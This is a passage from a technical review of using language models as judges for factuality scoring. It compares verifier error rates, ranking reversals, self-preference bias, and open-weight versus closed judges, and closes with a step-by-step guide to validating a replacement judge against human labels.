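The rates also explain why Qwen's score for InstructGPT was only 0.3 points off. InstructGPT's human score is almost exactly the score at which Qwen's errors cancel out. Qwen is still the worst of the four at separating supported from unsupported claims. It reduced PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT from 13.2 points to 2.9.

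These rates are only illustrative, because each verifier has three points and two of them define the line, leaving only one to test it. The calculation also assumes that the human and machine scores count the same claims, but the machine scores may leave out the irrelevant claims in the human data. If they do, the line for Gemma implies a t of 75 percent instead of 85.5, and its prediction for ChatGPT is 3.5 points too low instead of 1.1.

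The calculation also assumes that a verifier has the same error rates for all three subject models. This seems wrong, because ChatGPT's measured score is above the line for every verifier. The verifiers accepted either too many of ChatGPT's claims or too few of the other models'.

### When the ranking changes

If a verifier's error rates are the same for every subject model and t is greater than f, a better model has a higher expected score, so only chance can reverse the order. All four of Lage and Ostermann's verifiers ranked the three models correctly, even Qwen and Olmo.

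The order can change when the rates differ between subject models. Suppose model A is better than model B, but the verifier accepts unsupported claims more often when B wrote them. B overtakes A if the difference in f is greater than:

(t − f) × (p of A − p of B) / (1 − p of B)

If the true scores are 60 percent for A and 55 percent for B, Gemma's estimated rates leave room for a gap of about seven percentage points between how often it accepts B's unsupported claims and how often it accepts A's. With a larger gap, such as 22 percent for A and 30 percent for B, it would rank B first.

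The 2023 results suggest that differences of this size are common. Min and colleagues reported how well each verifier identified unsupported claims, as an F1 score. Together with the human and machine scores, this determines how many unsupported claims the verifier caught:

Unsupported claims caught = F1 × (unsupported share + rejected share) / 2

Human annotators found 57.5 percent of InstructGPT's claims unsupported, and ChatGPT, as the verifier, rejected 52.4 percent. With its F1 score of 0.875, it must have caught 48.1 of the 57.5 points, so it accepted the remaining 16 percent of the unsupported claims. The same calculation gives these rates:

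| Verifier | InstructGPT's unsupported claims accepted (percent) | ChatGPT's unsupported claims accepted (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 16 | 26 |
| LLaMA alone | 31 | 51 |
| LLaMA with the non-parametric model | 16 | 30 |

All three verifiers let through far more of ChatGPT's false statements than of InstructGPT's. The figures assume that the F1 scores and the factuality scores come from the same verdicts. (PerplexityAI is missing because its two published results imply different shares of unsupported claims, about 18 and 28.5 percent.)

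ChatGPT's errors may be more plausible or closer to the wording of the Wikipedia passages, which could explain the pattern. In one example of a plausible error from Min and colleagues, LLaMA, acting as the verifier, accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although a passage called him Canadian. They attribute this mistake to an association between names and nationalities. A subject model with the same association would tend to make the errors that such a verifier misses.

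With LLaMA alone as the judge, the different error rates reversed a ranking in which PerplexityAI led ChatGPT by 13 points. The human scores were 71.5 percent for PerplexityAI and 58.3 for ChatGPT, while LLaMA gave them 71.6 and 75.4. Adding the non-parametric model restored the correct order.

Whether the subject model uses search also matters. When the verifiers received no passages and had to rely on what they had learned in training, the best subject model came last:

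| Verifier without passages | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| ChatGPT | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |

PerplexityAI takes facts from search results, including facts that a language model may not have learned. A verifier without evidence is likely to reject some of those facts. It may also accept another language model's errors because they resemble what it has learned.

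Passages fix much of this problem, but they also introduce other errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that ChatGPT had mislabeled when given passages. For 70 percent of them, the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. A different verifier would probably not fix most of these errors, and two verifiers that read the same passages may agree on the wrong label.

### Judges related to the subject model

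In the 2023 data, ChatGPT was lenient toward its own false claims, and the LLaMA verifiers were even more lenient toward them. So although a judge may favor answers from its own model family, that alone can't explain ChatGPT's leniency.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor their own answers when comparing two answers. They selected questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative. A judge that still picks its own answer may be biased, or the question may be too hard for it. To separate these explanations, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how the judge's choice changed.

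Across 16 models and nine data sets, the difficulty of judging accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. But some bias remained. On one set of general instructions, Gemma 2 9B gave its own worse answers a 43.5 percent chance of winning, 22.9 points more than it gave comparable answers from other models.

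In these tests, the judge chooses between two answers. Such a preference is less likely to affect a verifier that checks one claim against a passage, but the verifier may still have learned the same falsehoods as the subject model. When a judge is related to a subject model, t and f are worth estimating separately for that subject model.

### Using one correction for two models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimating t and f once and using them to correct every subject model's scores can go badly wrong. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, using two other models as judges. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

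| Method | Gemma's lead, judged by Mistral Large (points) | Gemma's lead, judged by Gemma 4 31B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with the same rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges scored the weaker model higher, and the shared correction multiplied its false lead by 2.6 with Mistral Large as the judge and by 1.9 with Gemma 4 31B. Both were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, t − f was 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. The correction divides any mismatch between the shared rates and the true ones by t − f, so the resulting error grows as the judge gets weaker.

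Using separate rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the confidence intervals were around 100 points wide. PPI++ starts from the human score on a labeled sample of each model's answers. It then adjusts that score by part of the difference between the judge's scores on all the answers and on the sample. It correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated the lead.

The shared correction also gave Qwen a false lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points in mathematics, where the two models were almost tied. The measured difference in t − f between the models was small enough in mathematics to be due to chance. So when two models are close, a shared correction can produce a false lead even if a test finds no clear difference in error rates.

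Fiedler studied whole answers, but a claim verifier with good evidence will often have a larger t − f. Gemma's estimated slope in OpenFActScore is 0.64, so the correction would multiply an error in m by about 1.6, compared with 5.5 for a slope of 0.18.

### Regrading with an open judge

Amatya and colleagues graded short answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, first with GPT-4o, a closed model, and then with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Up to a third of the labels changed.

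| Subject model | Accuracy, GPT-4o (percent) | Accuracy, gpt-oss-120b (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 47.1 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 45.9 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 18.6 |

The large differences remained when the open judge replaced the closed one. FactGRPO was 18.5 points below the untrained model with the closed judge and 17.2 points below it with the open one. For FAITH, the gap grew from 24.6 to 28.0 points. Among the top four models, the range shrank from 3.2 points to 1.2, and FLAME overtook FactAlign, although neither model's lead over the other means much.

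Accuracy changed by at most 6.3 points, far less than the share of labels that changed. Many of the label changes must have canceled out or moved answers between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy.

The open judge may also be less lenient than the table suggests. It left up to 58 answers ungraded, and Amatya and colleagues excluded these from its results. If the untrained model had 58 ungraded answers, counting them as wrong would lower its accuracy from 46.6 to 43.3 percent, only 1.7 points above GPT-4o's figure.

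On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy differed by no more than half a point between the judges. The judge usually compares a name, date or number with the reference, which leaves less room for interpretation.

The judges in this test assessed whole answers, so it doesn't show how many verdicts would change in a claim-by-claim pipeline. Tests of full pipelines often change several parts at once. For example, Rajendhran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between VeriFastScore and VeriScore, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the judge because the extraction and search steps changed too.

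### A preregistered test of rankings

The most detailed recent test of changing judges, Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), concerns preferences, not factuality. Han and Kim set their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. Five closed models judged 4,000 pairs of answers from nine AI systems. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

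Han and Kim used Kendall's tau to compare each judge's ranking of the systems with the ranking from the human votes. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so tau can be converted into the number of pairs in the wrong order.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
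| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The median tau was 0.67, below the 0.8 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the threshold for a stable ranking. Flash-Lite and Haiku ranked the systems well despite low agreement on single votes, but disagreements distort a ranking more when they favor particular systems. A judge's developer was a poor predictor of the direction of its bias. Luna, an OpenAI model, rated Anthropic's systems much higher than the voters did, while Haiku, an Anthropic model, rated them lower.

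Collecting more verdicts reduces random error but doesn't change a judge's bias. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet, Opus and Luna never reached a stable, correct result on between 26 and 70 percent of the system pairs with a clear human preference.

Adding a second judge helped with Luna, but not with Haiku or Flash-Lite. On the 23 pairs where the human preference was statistically significant, Haiku and Flash-Lite each got 22 right and made the same mistake on the other one, so their agreement added no information. Luna reached a conclusion on 14 pairs and got seven right. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Haiku shared, seven of eight were right, but the other 15 pairs had no result. Comparing a judge with a second one can therefore help identify a bad judge, but it can't replace human labels.

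These results don't carry over directly to factuality scores. A vote for the better answer can depend on tone, length or formatting, and each human label was a single user's vote. A claim verifier answers a narrower question and has evidence to check. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain part of its poor result. The study included no open judges because Han and Kim dropped the only open-weight model in their original plan.

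## Open and closed judges compared

In published tests, good open models now judge short claims about as accurately as closed models when given the right evidence. Small open models are less accurate than closed ones when they have to find the relevant passage among several pages, or when the prompt includes the whole answer the claim came from. The rest of the pipeline often affects accuracy more than whether the judge is open or closed.

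### How closed pipelines work

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, came out in 2024 and became the model for many later scorers. It takes an answer through five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into individual claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. It drops claims that have nothing to do with the question.
4. It writes search queries for each remaining claim and reads the Google results.
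5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

According to *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, SAFE ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and searched through Serper.

SAFE is expensive because it produces so many claims. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, ran it with GPT-4o-mini on answers averaging 465 words. SAFE extracted 94 claims per answer, compared with 34 for VeriScore, and ran one search per claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 23,000 tokens per answer, six times as many as with VeriScore. Wang and colleagues did not run SAFE on any other model because of the cost.

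Even these figures may be too low. They are based on 125 model calls per answer, almost exactly one for each of the 31 sentences and one for each claim. That total doesn't include separate calls to rewrite the claims and check their relevance.

Measured against human labels, SAFE's balanced accuracy averaged 55.3 percent over five sets of answers, little better than guessing, while the open VeriFastScore averaged 66.9 percent. Part of the gap may come from the test's scoring rule, which marked a sentence unsupported if any of its claims failed. SAFE extracted about three claims per sentence, so a mistake on any one of them could cause a true sentence to be marked unsupported.

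For its evaluation, *FactAlign* (2024) made SAFE cheaper by replacing Google with a local Wikipedia search. This version's counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with the original SAFE's, but the correlation was lower, at 0.82, for unsupported claims, which matter most for finding errors.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding checks long answers against a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens, so it needs no search. Three closed models first decide whether an answer is eligible and then whether the document supports it, and the final score combines their assessments. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) lists the original judges as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using models from three companies limits the effect of any one judge's bias but triples the number of calls compared with a single judge.

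*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a second version of the test with improved judges, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. It also added tests of how well models answer questions about images, recall facts and use a search tool. Closed judges also remain common elsewhere. *Only Say What You Know* uses GPT-5, and the chess scorer by Hebbar and colleagues uses GPT-5.4.

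### How ElementCheck works

In the fullest recent comparison, Wang and colleagues ran three scoring pipelines on the same five models, three closed and two open-weight. Two of the pipelines, VeriScore and FastFact, already existed. FastFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model is confident of its verdict.

The third was their own method, ElementCheck. It checks whole sentences and breaks them up only if they are complicated:

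1. A model removes sentences that nobody could check, and replaces pronouns with names.
2. It lists the pairs of people, things or dates that the sentence connects. These pairs form a graph.
3. The program searches Google for the sentence and keeps the first ten snippets.
4. If the graph is in one piece and no two items are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it judges each pair, with the full sentence still in the prompt.
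5. If the evidence contradicts any pair, the sentence counts as contradicted. If it supports every pair, the sentence counts as supported. If some pairs remain undecided, the program turns them into new claims and searches again.

The sentence about Ingrid Solvang covers her post in Bergen and her prize-winning field guide. The graph links Solvang to the university and to the guide, and links the guide to mosses, to 1968 and to the prize. The longest distance, from the university to the prize, is three links, so the verifier would judge the sentence as a whole. If the sentence also named the prize's founder, that distance would grow to four links, and the verifier would check each pair.

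The result is the share of sentences that are supported, which differs from factual precision. Solvang's original two-sentence biography would score 0/2 instead of 5/7.

The second search accounts for much of ElementCheck's accuracy. Without the graph, GPT-4o-mini had a balanced accuracy of 55.3 percent with one search and 70.5 percent when undecided sentences got a second search. The share of unsupported sentences it caught rose from 16 to 52 percent. Reading 20 snippets instead of 10 didn't help. Adding the graph cut the share of sentences that needed another search from 59 to 21 percent and left the accuracy about the same.

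### Three pipelines on five models

The main test set, FastFact-Sent, contains 5,020 sentences from 380 long answers. The answers include biographies and responses to expert questions and everyday writing tasks. People had already extracted and labeled the claims in these answers, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to match each claim to its sentence. Two annotators checked 500 of these matches; one agreed with 97.4 percent of them and the other with 95.2 percent.

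About 82 percent of the sentences are supported. In the next table, coverage is the share of the labeled sentences for which a pipeline produced any verdict, and the figures are averages over the five parts of FastFact-Sent.

| Model | VeriScore, coverage | VeriScore, balanced accuracy | FastFact, coverage | FastFact, balanced accuracy | ElementCheck, coverage | ElementCheck, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
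| GPT-4o-mini | 84.7 | 69.5 | 79.8 | 61.9 | 84.8 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.9 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 69.9 | 91.7 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.8 | 59.3 | 88.3 | 62.2 | 92.7 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open weights) | 91.9 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 59.2 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (open weights) | 91.3 | 66.7 | 46.8 | 61.4 | 91.4 | 72.4 |

(All figures are percentages.)

No model is best in every pipeline. The two open models have the highest balanced accuracy in ElementCheck, but GPT-5.1 is less than a point behind. In FastFact, GPT-5.1 leads both open models by more than eight points. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the five models, is best in VeriScore.

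The pipeline matters more than the model. Moving Qwen3-235B from FastFact to ElementCheck raises its balanced accuracy by 11 points, while the best and worst models in ElementCheck are less than four points apart.

Coverage complicates these comparisons because balanced accuracy includes only the sentences that received a verdict. In the FastFact pipeline, Qwen3-235B judged fewer than half of the sentences, and those may have been easier or harder than the rest. For GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues removed this effect by comparing the three pipelines on 2,468 sentences that all three had judged. VeriScore reached 74.4 percent, ElementCheck 73.8 and FastFact 65.1. VeriScore's lead over ElementCheck could easily be due to chance, so ElementCheck's advantages with this model are its lower cost and its ability to distinguish contradicted sentences from undecided ones.

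VeriScore's coverage figures also need checking, because they are identical to one decimal place for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on all five parts of the test set. Two different extractors are unlikely to produce this result, so the runs may have shared an extractor, or someone may have copied the numbers by mistake.

Wang and colleagues also tested the pipelines on two small sets of scientific answers, one about vaccine adjuvants and one about catalysts. Qwen3-235B did especially well with ElementCheck, with balanced accuracies of 74.0 percent on adjuvants and 62.8 percent on catalysts, compared with 66.4 and 56.7 percent for GPT-5.1. The catalyst labels are less reliable, because every sentence the experts had not marked as wrong counted as supported.

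### Changing only the verifier

The main comparison changes the extractor and the verifier at the same time. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini's extracted sentences and the search results, and replaced only the verifier with one of two smaller open models, Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Another test used GPT-4o-mini's graphs with GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B as verifiers. The table combines these last two tests.

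| Verifier | Balanced accuracy, two labels (percent) | Balanced accuracy, three labels (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (open weights) | 74.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open weights) | 74.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 75.1 | 58.4 |

All three open verifiers did better than both closed ones. Repeating the GPT-4o-mini run three times changed its score by about 0.2 points, so run-to-run variation can't explain Qwen3.6-27B's lead of 3.8 points. Each score is also uncertain by about two points either way because the number of unsupported sentences is limited, so the order of the three Qwen models could be due to chance.

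This is good evidence that an open verifier can replace GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. GPT-5.1 is a stronger baseline, though it is also about a year old. Both tests relied on GPT-4o-mini for extraction, so they don't show how a fully open pipeline would perform.

Higher balanced accuracy also doesn't make a new judge's scores comparable with the old ones. With ElementCheck, GPT-4o-mini accepted 86.5 percent of the supported sentences and rejected 56.1 percent of the unsupported ones, while GPT-5.1 accepted 67.0 percent and rejected 79.8 percent. If 82 percent of the sentences in a set are supported, these rates produce scores of about 79 and 58 percent. Switching from one closed model to another can therefore lower a score by about 20 points. Wang and colleagues did not publish these rates for the two smaller Qwen models, so a user would have to measure them.

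### When the prompt includes the whole answer

The strongest evidence against an easy switch from closed to open judges comes from a Japanese benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces JSFactCheckBench, built from 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media. Eleven language models wrote 170 answers, and one of them, Llama 3 8B, split all the answers into claims. The benchmark contains 1,913 of these claims, each checked by three annotators at about $7.50 per claim.

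Every label holds for a stated date, since the answers to 46 percent of the questions can change over time. This reference date is the day on which the evidence was collected, such as February 15, 2026, unless the claim itself gives a time. The annotators could use only pages from 1,397 approved web domains:

- Japanese government, academic, corporate and other organizational domains
- members of the national newspaper association
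- companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly on politics, disasters and similar subjects

Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might already state the verdict.

They then tested six judges on the 1,738 claims labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The judges received the passage that had decided the label, the page containing it, or extracts from up to ten candidate pages. One version of the prompt contained only the claim, the date and the evidence. Another also included the question and the full answer.

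| Judge | Passage, claim only | Passage, with answer | One page, claim only | One page, with answer | Several pages, claim only | Several pages, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow (open) | 68.4 | 35.0 | 58.2 | 34.4 | 52.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-Swallow (open) | 66.6 | 35.2 | 65.4 | 39.2 | 62.2 | 38.6 |
| LLM-jp-4 (open) | 74.1 | 37.0 | 67.5 | 42.2 | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja (open) | 74.5 | 33.4 | 66.4 | 34.0 | 58.4 | 32.4 |
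| GPT-5.1 | 77.6 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 70.7 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 71.4 | 70.7 | 69.1 |

(Figures are macro-F1 scores out of 100. The date is in every prompt.)

Adding the question and answer lowered the open models' scores by 17 to 41 points and the closed models' by 1 to 6. Random guessing scores 31.3, so some of the open judges did hardly better than chance. The full answer seems to have made them too likely to label claims as supported. With the deciding passage in the prompt, LLM-jp-4 labeled 54 percent of the claims supported without the answer and 93 percent with it, even though its instructions were to judge only the target claim and not to treat the answer as evidence.

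The open models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, so the test can't separate the effect of open weights from that of size. A much larger open model might have performed as well as GPT-5.1. An atomic-claim scorer can avoid the problem by giving the verifier only a self-contained claim and its evidence.

Under those conditions, with one page of evidence and no surrounding answer, the small models were about as accurate as the closed ones. LLM-jp-4 and Qwen3-Swallow, both with eight billion parameters, each labeled 74.1 percent of the claims correctly, as did GPT-5.1. Sonnet 5 reached 74.6 percent. On the claims that directly answered the question, LLM-jp-4 scored 71.0 percent, GPT-5.1 70.7 percent, and Sonnet 5 67.0 percent.

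Stating the reference date had a smaller effect. It changed scores by up to 6.3 points, but the change was statistically significant only for three of the open models. Llama-3.1-Swallow gained the most, when given several pages of evidence. The date takes only one line in the prompt, so it is worth including for claims that can go out of date.

### Overstated claims about research

Deciding whether a conclusion goes further than its evidence is harder than checking a date or a job title. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge this for 482 claims from 20 computer science papers. For each paper, the model received a sheet listing the methods and results. It labeled each claim as supported, overstated, contradicted, an interpretation or not covered by the sheet.

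Two PhD students then labeled 40 of the claims from the same material, without seeing the model's labels.

| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's label | Claims checked | Label confirmed by both students |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12 | 9 |
| Overstated or contradicted | 12 | 0 |
| Interpretation | 8 | 4 |
| Not covered | 8 | 4 |

The two students agreed with each other on 30 of the 40 claims, but the model agreed with one of them on only 19 and with the other on only 21. Liao and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from the model's labels. A factuality scorer with this judge would be right about most of the claims it accepted, but its list of overstated claims would be too unreliable to use.

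The sample is small, and requiring both students to agree is a strict test. The model labeled only 5 percent of all claims as overstated or contradicted, so the overall error rate would be lower than in this sample. No closed model did the same labeling, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

The same model did well on a different task in the same study. Liao and colleagues inserted sentences of a known type into the paragraphs and asked the model to identify qualifications that the source did not support. It found 300 of the 308 unsupported qualifications and wrongly flagged eight of 133 other sentences. A model's success on one kind of judgment is therefore poor evidence of how well it will do on another, even with the same kind of text.

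### Evidence from related tasks

A newer closed model is not always the more reliable judge. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a logical formula preserved the meaning of a written requirement. They compared the verdicts with expert labels on 598 formulas, deliberately including many disputed cases.

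| Judge | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (open weights) | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open weights) | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 were too strict about wording. They rejected formulas that used "patient_discharged" where the reference had "discharged", although the instructions allowed such changes. Among the audited formulas that Llama accepted and these two closed models rejected, the experts agreed with Llama on 160 and with the closed models on 26. A claim verifier could also wrongly reject a claim because the evidence phrases it differently, but this test doesn't measure how often that happens.

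*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared a larger group of judges, which checked research reports and code against lists of requirements. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 came second on the research reports and fourth on the code. Nine models had a balanced accuracy above 90 percent on the reports, compared with 94.5 percent for people.

*OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a program has completed a task on a computer. Closed models did better on average, mainly because small open models lowered the open models' average. The best open models were close behind the best closed ones. The top judges struggled with the same difficult cases regardless of developer, so adding a closed judge to an open one may not catch the open judge's errors on those cases.

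Among studies of factuality scoring, *VetScore* tested the most recent models, comparing nine judges with veterinary experts. Its scores correlated well with the experts' even when the judge was small, although some open-weight judges were far too lenient. Gemini 3.6 Flash came closest to the experts' overall rate, but neither it nor GPT-5.1 nor Sonnet 5 is among the strongest closed models of late 2026. The best closed judges could therefore lead open ones by more than these tests suggest.

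### Where open judges have the advantage

**Cost.** Small specialized verifiers save the most money. MiniCheck's run cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Open and closed general chat models process similar amounts of text, so their relative cost depends on prices and hardware. For each answer, ElementCheck used about 35,500 tokens with GPT-5.1 and 36,700 with Qwen3-235B.

These models differ widely in the hardware they need. Niwa and colleagues ran each of their open models on one A40 graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up about 54 gigabytes, slightly too much for that card, though they would fit at lower precision. The weights of Qwen3-235B take up about 470 gigabytes, so running it locally makes sense only for someone who scores a very large number of answers or already has the machines.

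An open judge also does nothing about the price of searching. ElementCheck still made 21 searches per answer, and VeriScore 34.

A local judge lets an organization score confidential answers without sending them to another company. Aruta and colleagues built their system this way so that industrial users could keep their requirements in-house. But a scorer that checks claims by live web search still sends the content of each claim to the search service, so full privacy also requires a local knowledge source.

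Studies that use an open judge are easier to repeat because downloaded weights stay the same. The owner of a closed model can change it without telling users, and *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out that nobody can then repeat the original study.

However, an open model's verdicts can vary even when its weights are fixed. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found that an open model with nine billion parameters could give different verdicts on identical requests. The variation fell when a single loaded copy of the model handled every request. They suspect the server's caching of earlier prompts but did not isolate the cause. Keeping an exact record therefore requires saving the verdicts along with the model.

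Some cloud services refuse certain inputs. In the tests by Aruta and colleagues, a provider's safety filter blocked a few requests, which then counted as errors. This could happen more often when scoring factuality on medical or security topics. A local model at least has no filter that the user can't control.

Most of these advantages depend on running the model locally. Liao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash through its provider's service, so they had to send the text to another company and rely on that company to keep the same version available.

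### Where closed judges have the advantage

**Long evidence.** Niwa and colleagues gave judges extracts from up to ten pages instead of the one correct page. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost at most 1.9 points when the prompt included the date, while the open models lost between 3 and 8 points. A strong closed judge therefore helps more in a pipeline that retrieves many pages than in one that supplies a single good passage, although a large open model might do as well.

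With VeriScore's pipeline, both GPT models were better than both open models at separating supported, contradicted and undecided sentences. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 each had a balanced accuracy of about 49 percent, compared with 46.5 percent for Qwen3-235B and 41.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. With ElementCheck, however, Qwen3-235B reached 56.2 percent and had the highest average of the four models. The closed models' lead therefore seems to depend as much on the prompts and search steps as on the models.

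Closed models take less setup, since a user needs only an account and many published prompts were written for closed models. An open model may run such a prompt without an error message and still produce poor results. For example, Qwen3-235B had 47 percent coverage in FastFact, and Qwen produced poor extractions in the OpenFActScore tests.

Some failures occur even when the model interprets the evidence correctly. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. Their open judge processed the right passage and concluded in its reasoning that the passage refuted the claim, but gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported this verdict, the program changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

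More broadly, their pipeline labeled 34 claims "not enough information" when the correct label was definite. For 33 of them, the judge had all the evidence it needed. It gave no definite verdict on 15 of these, and the program's own checks overturned its definite verdicts on the other 18. On one data set of real-world claims, these checks lowered accuracy by six points.

Ten judges from eight model families showed the same kinds of failure when given identical evidence, so switching models won't necessarily fix them. Saving the raw reply next to the final label makes these failures easy to find, whether the judge is open or closed.

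## Replacing a closed judge with an open one, step by step

A small team can test an open judge with a few hundred human labels and one extra run over saved data:

1. Decide what the scores are for, and write down how much error that use allows.
2. Save a set of answers, the claims extracted from them and the evidence for each claim.
3. Run the closed judge and the open judge on the same claims and evidence.
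4. Have people label a random sample of the claims.
5. Estimate how often each judge accepts supported and unsupported claims.
6. Accept or refuse the open judge according to the limits from step 1.
7. Rerun the whole pipeline with the open extractor.

### Fix the purpose first

| Use of the scores | What has to be right | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | The order of the models | Whether the judge's acceptance rates are similar for every subject model |
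| Reporting an absolute level | The share of supported claims | The margin of error of the corrected score |
| Finding single errors | Individual verdicts | The share of unsupported claims the judge rejects, and the share of its rejections that are right |
| Training reward | Verdicts on answers written to score well | Human labels on the trained model's new answers |

A judge is hardest to test in advance when it will serve as a training reward, because training changes the answers it scores. In a mild version of this problem, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had a model revise 40 machine learning research proposals six times using a judge's comments. Scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations, with no clear sign that the gains were specific to that judge. Training can optimize for a judge's scores much more strongly than six revisions do, so a team should label fresh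 answers at intervals during the run.

### Change only the judge

If both judges receive the same claims and passages, any difference in their verdicts comes from the model, its prompt or its settings. The open judge may need a different prompt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning the prompt on data that doesn't overlap with the human-labeled sample. Otherwise the sample will make the judge look better than it is.

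The prompt should require a fixed output format. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict, partly because the pilot gave the model very little room to reason. Enforcing the format through the service's settings removed almost all of these failures.

A team needs human labels to validate the open judge, even if it agrees closely with the closed one. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that on subjective questions, language models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but recovered only 58 to 66 percent of the human panel's agreement. The gap nearly closed on a question with a checkable answer. Claim verification is closer to that case, but a team still has to measure the gap for its own judge.

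### How many claims to label

If a judge agrees with people on a share a of n labeled claims, the 95 percent margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √[a(1 − a) / n]

For 85 percent agreement on 300 claims, this gives 4.0 points. The true margin is wider, because claims from one answer are related. If the search step finds the wrong page, for example, the judge may get several claims about the same person wrong. The design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to the statistician Leslie Kish, measures the loss:

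Design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the number of labeled claims per answer, and ρ measures how similar claims from the same answer are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would carry the same information. The table assumes 85 percent agreement and a ρ of 0.1.

| Labeled claims | Margin if claims were independent | Margin with 5 claims per answer | Margin with 30 claims per answer |
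|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 600 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

(Margins are in percentage points.)

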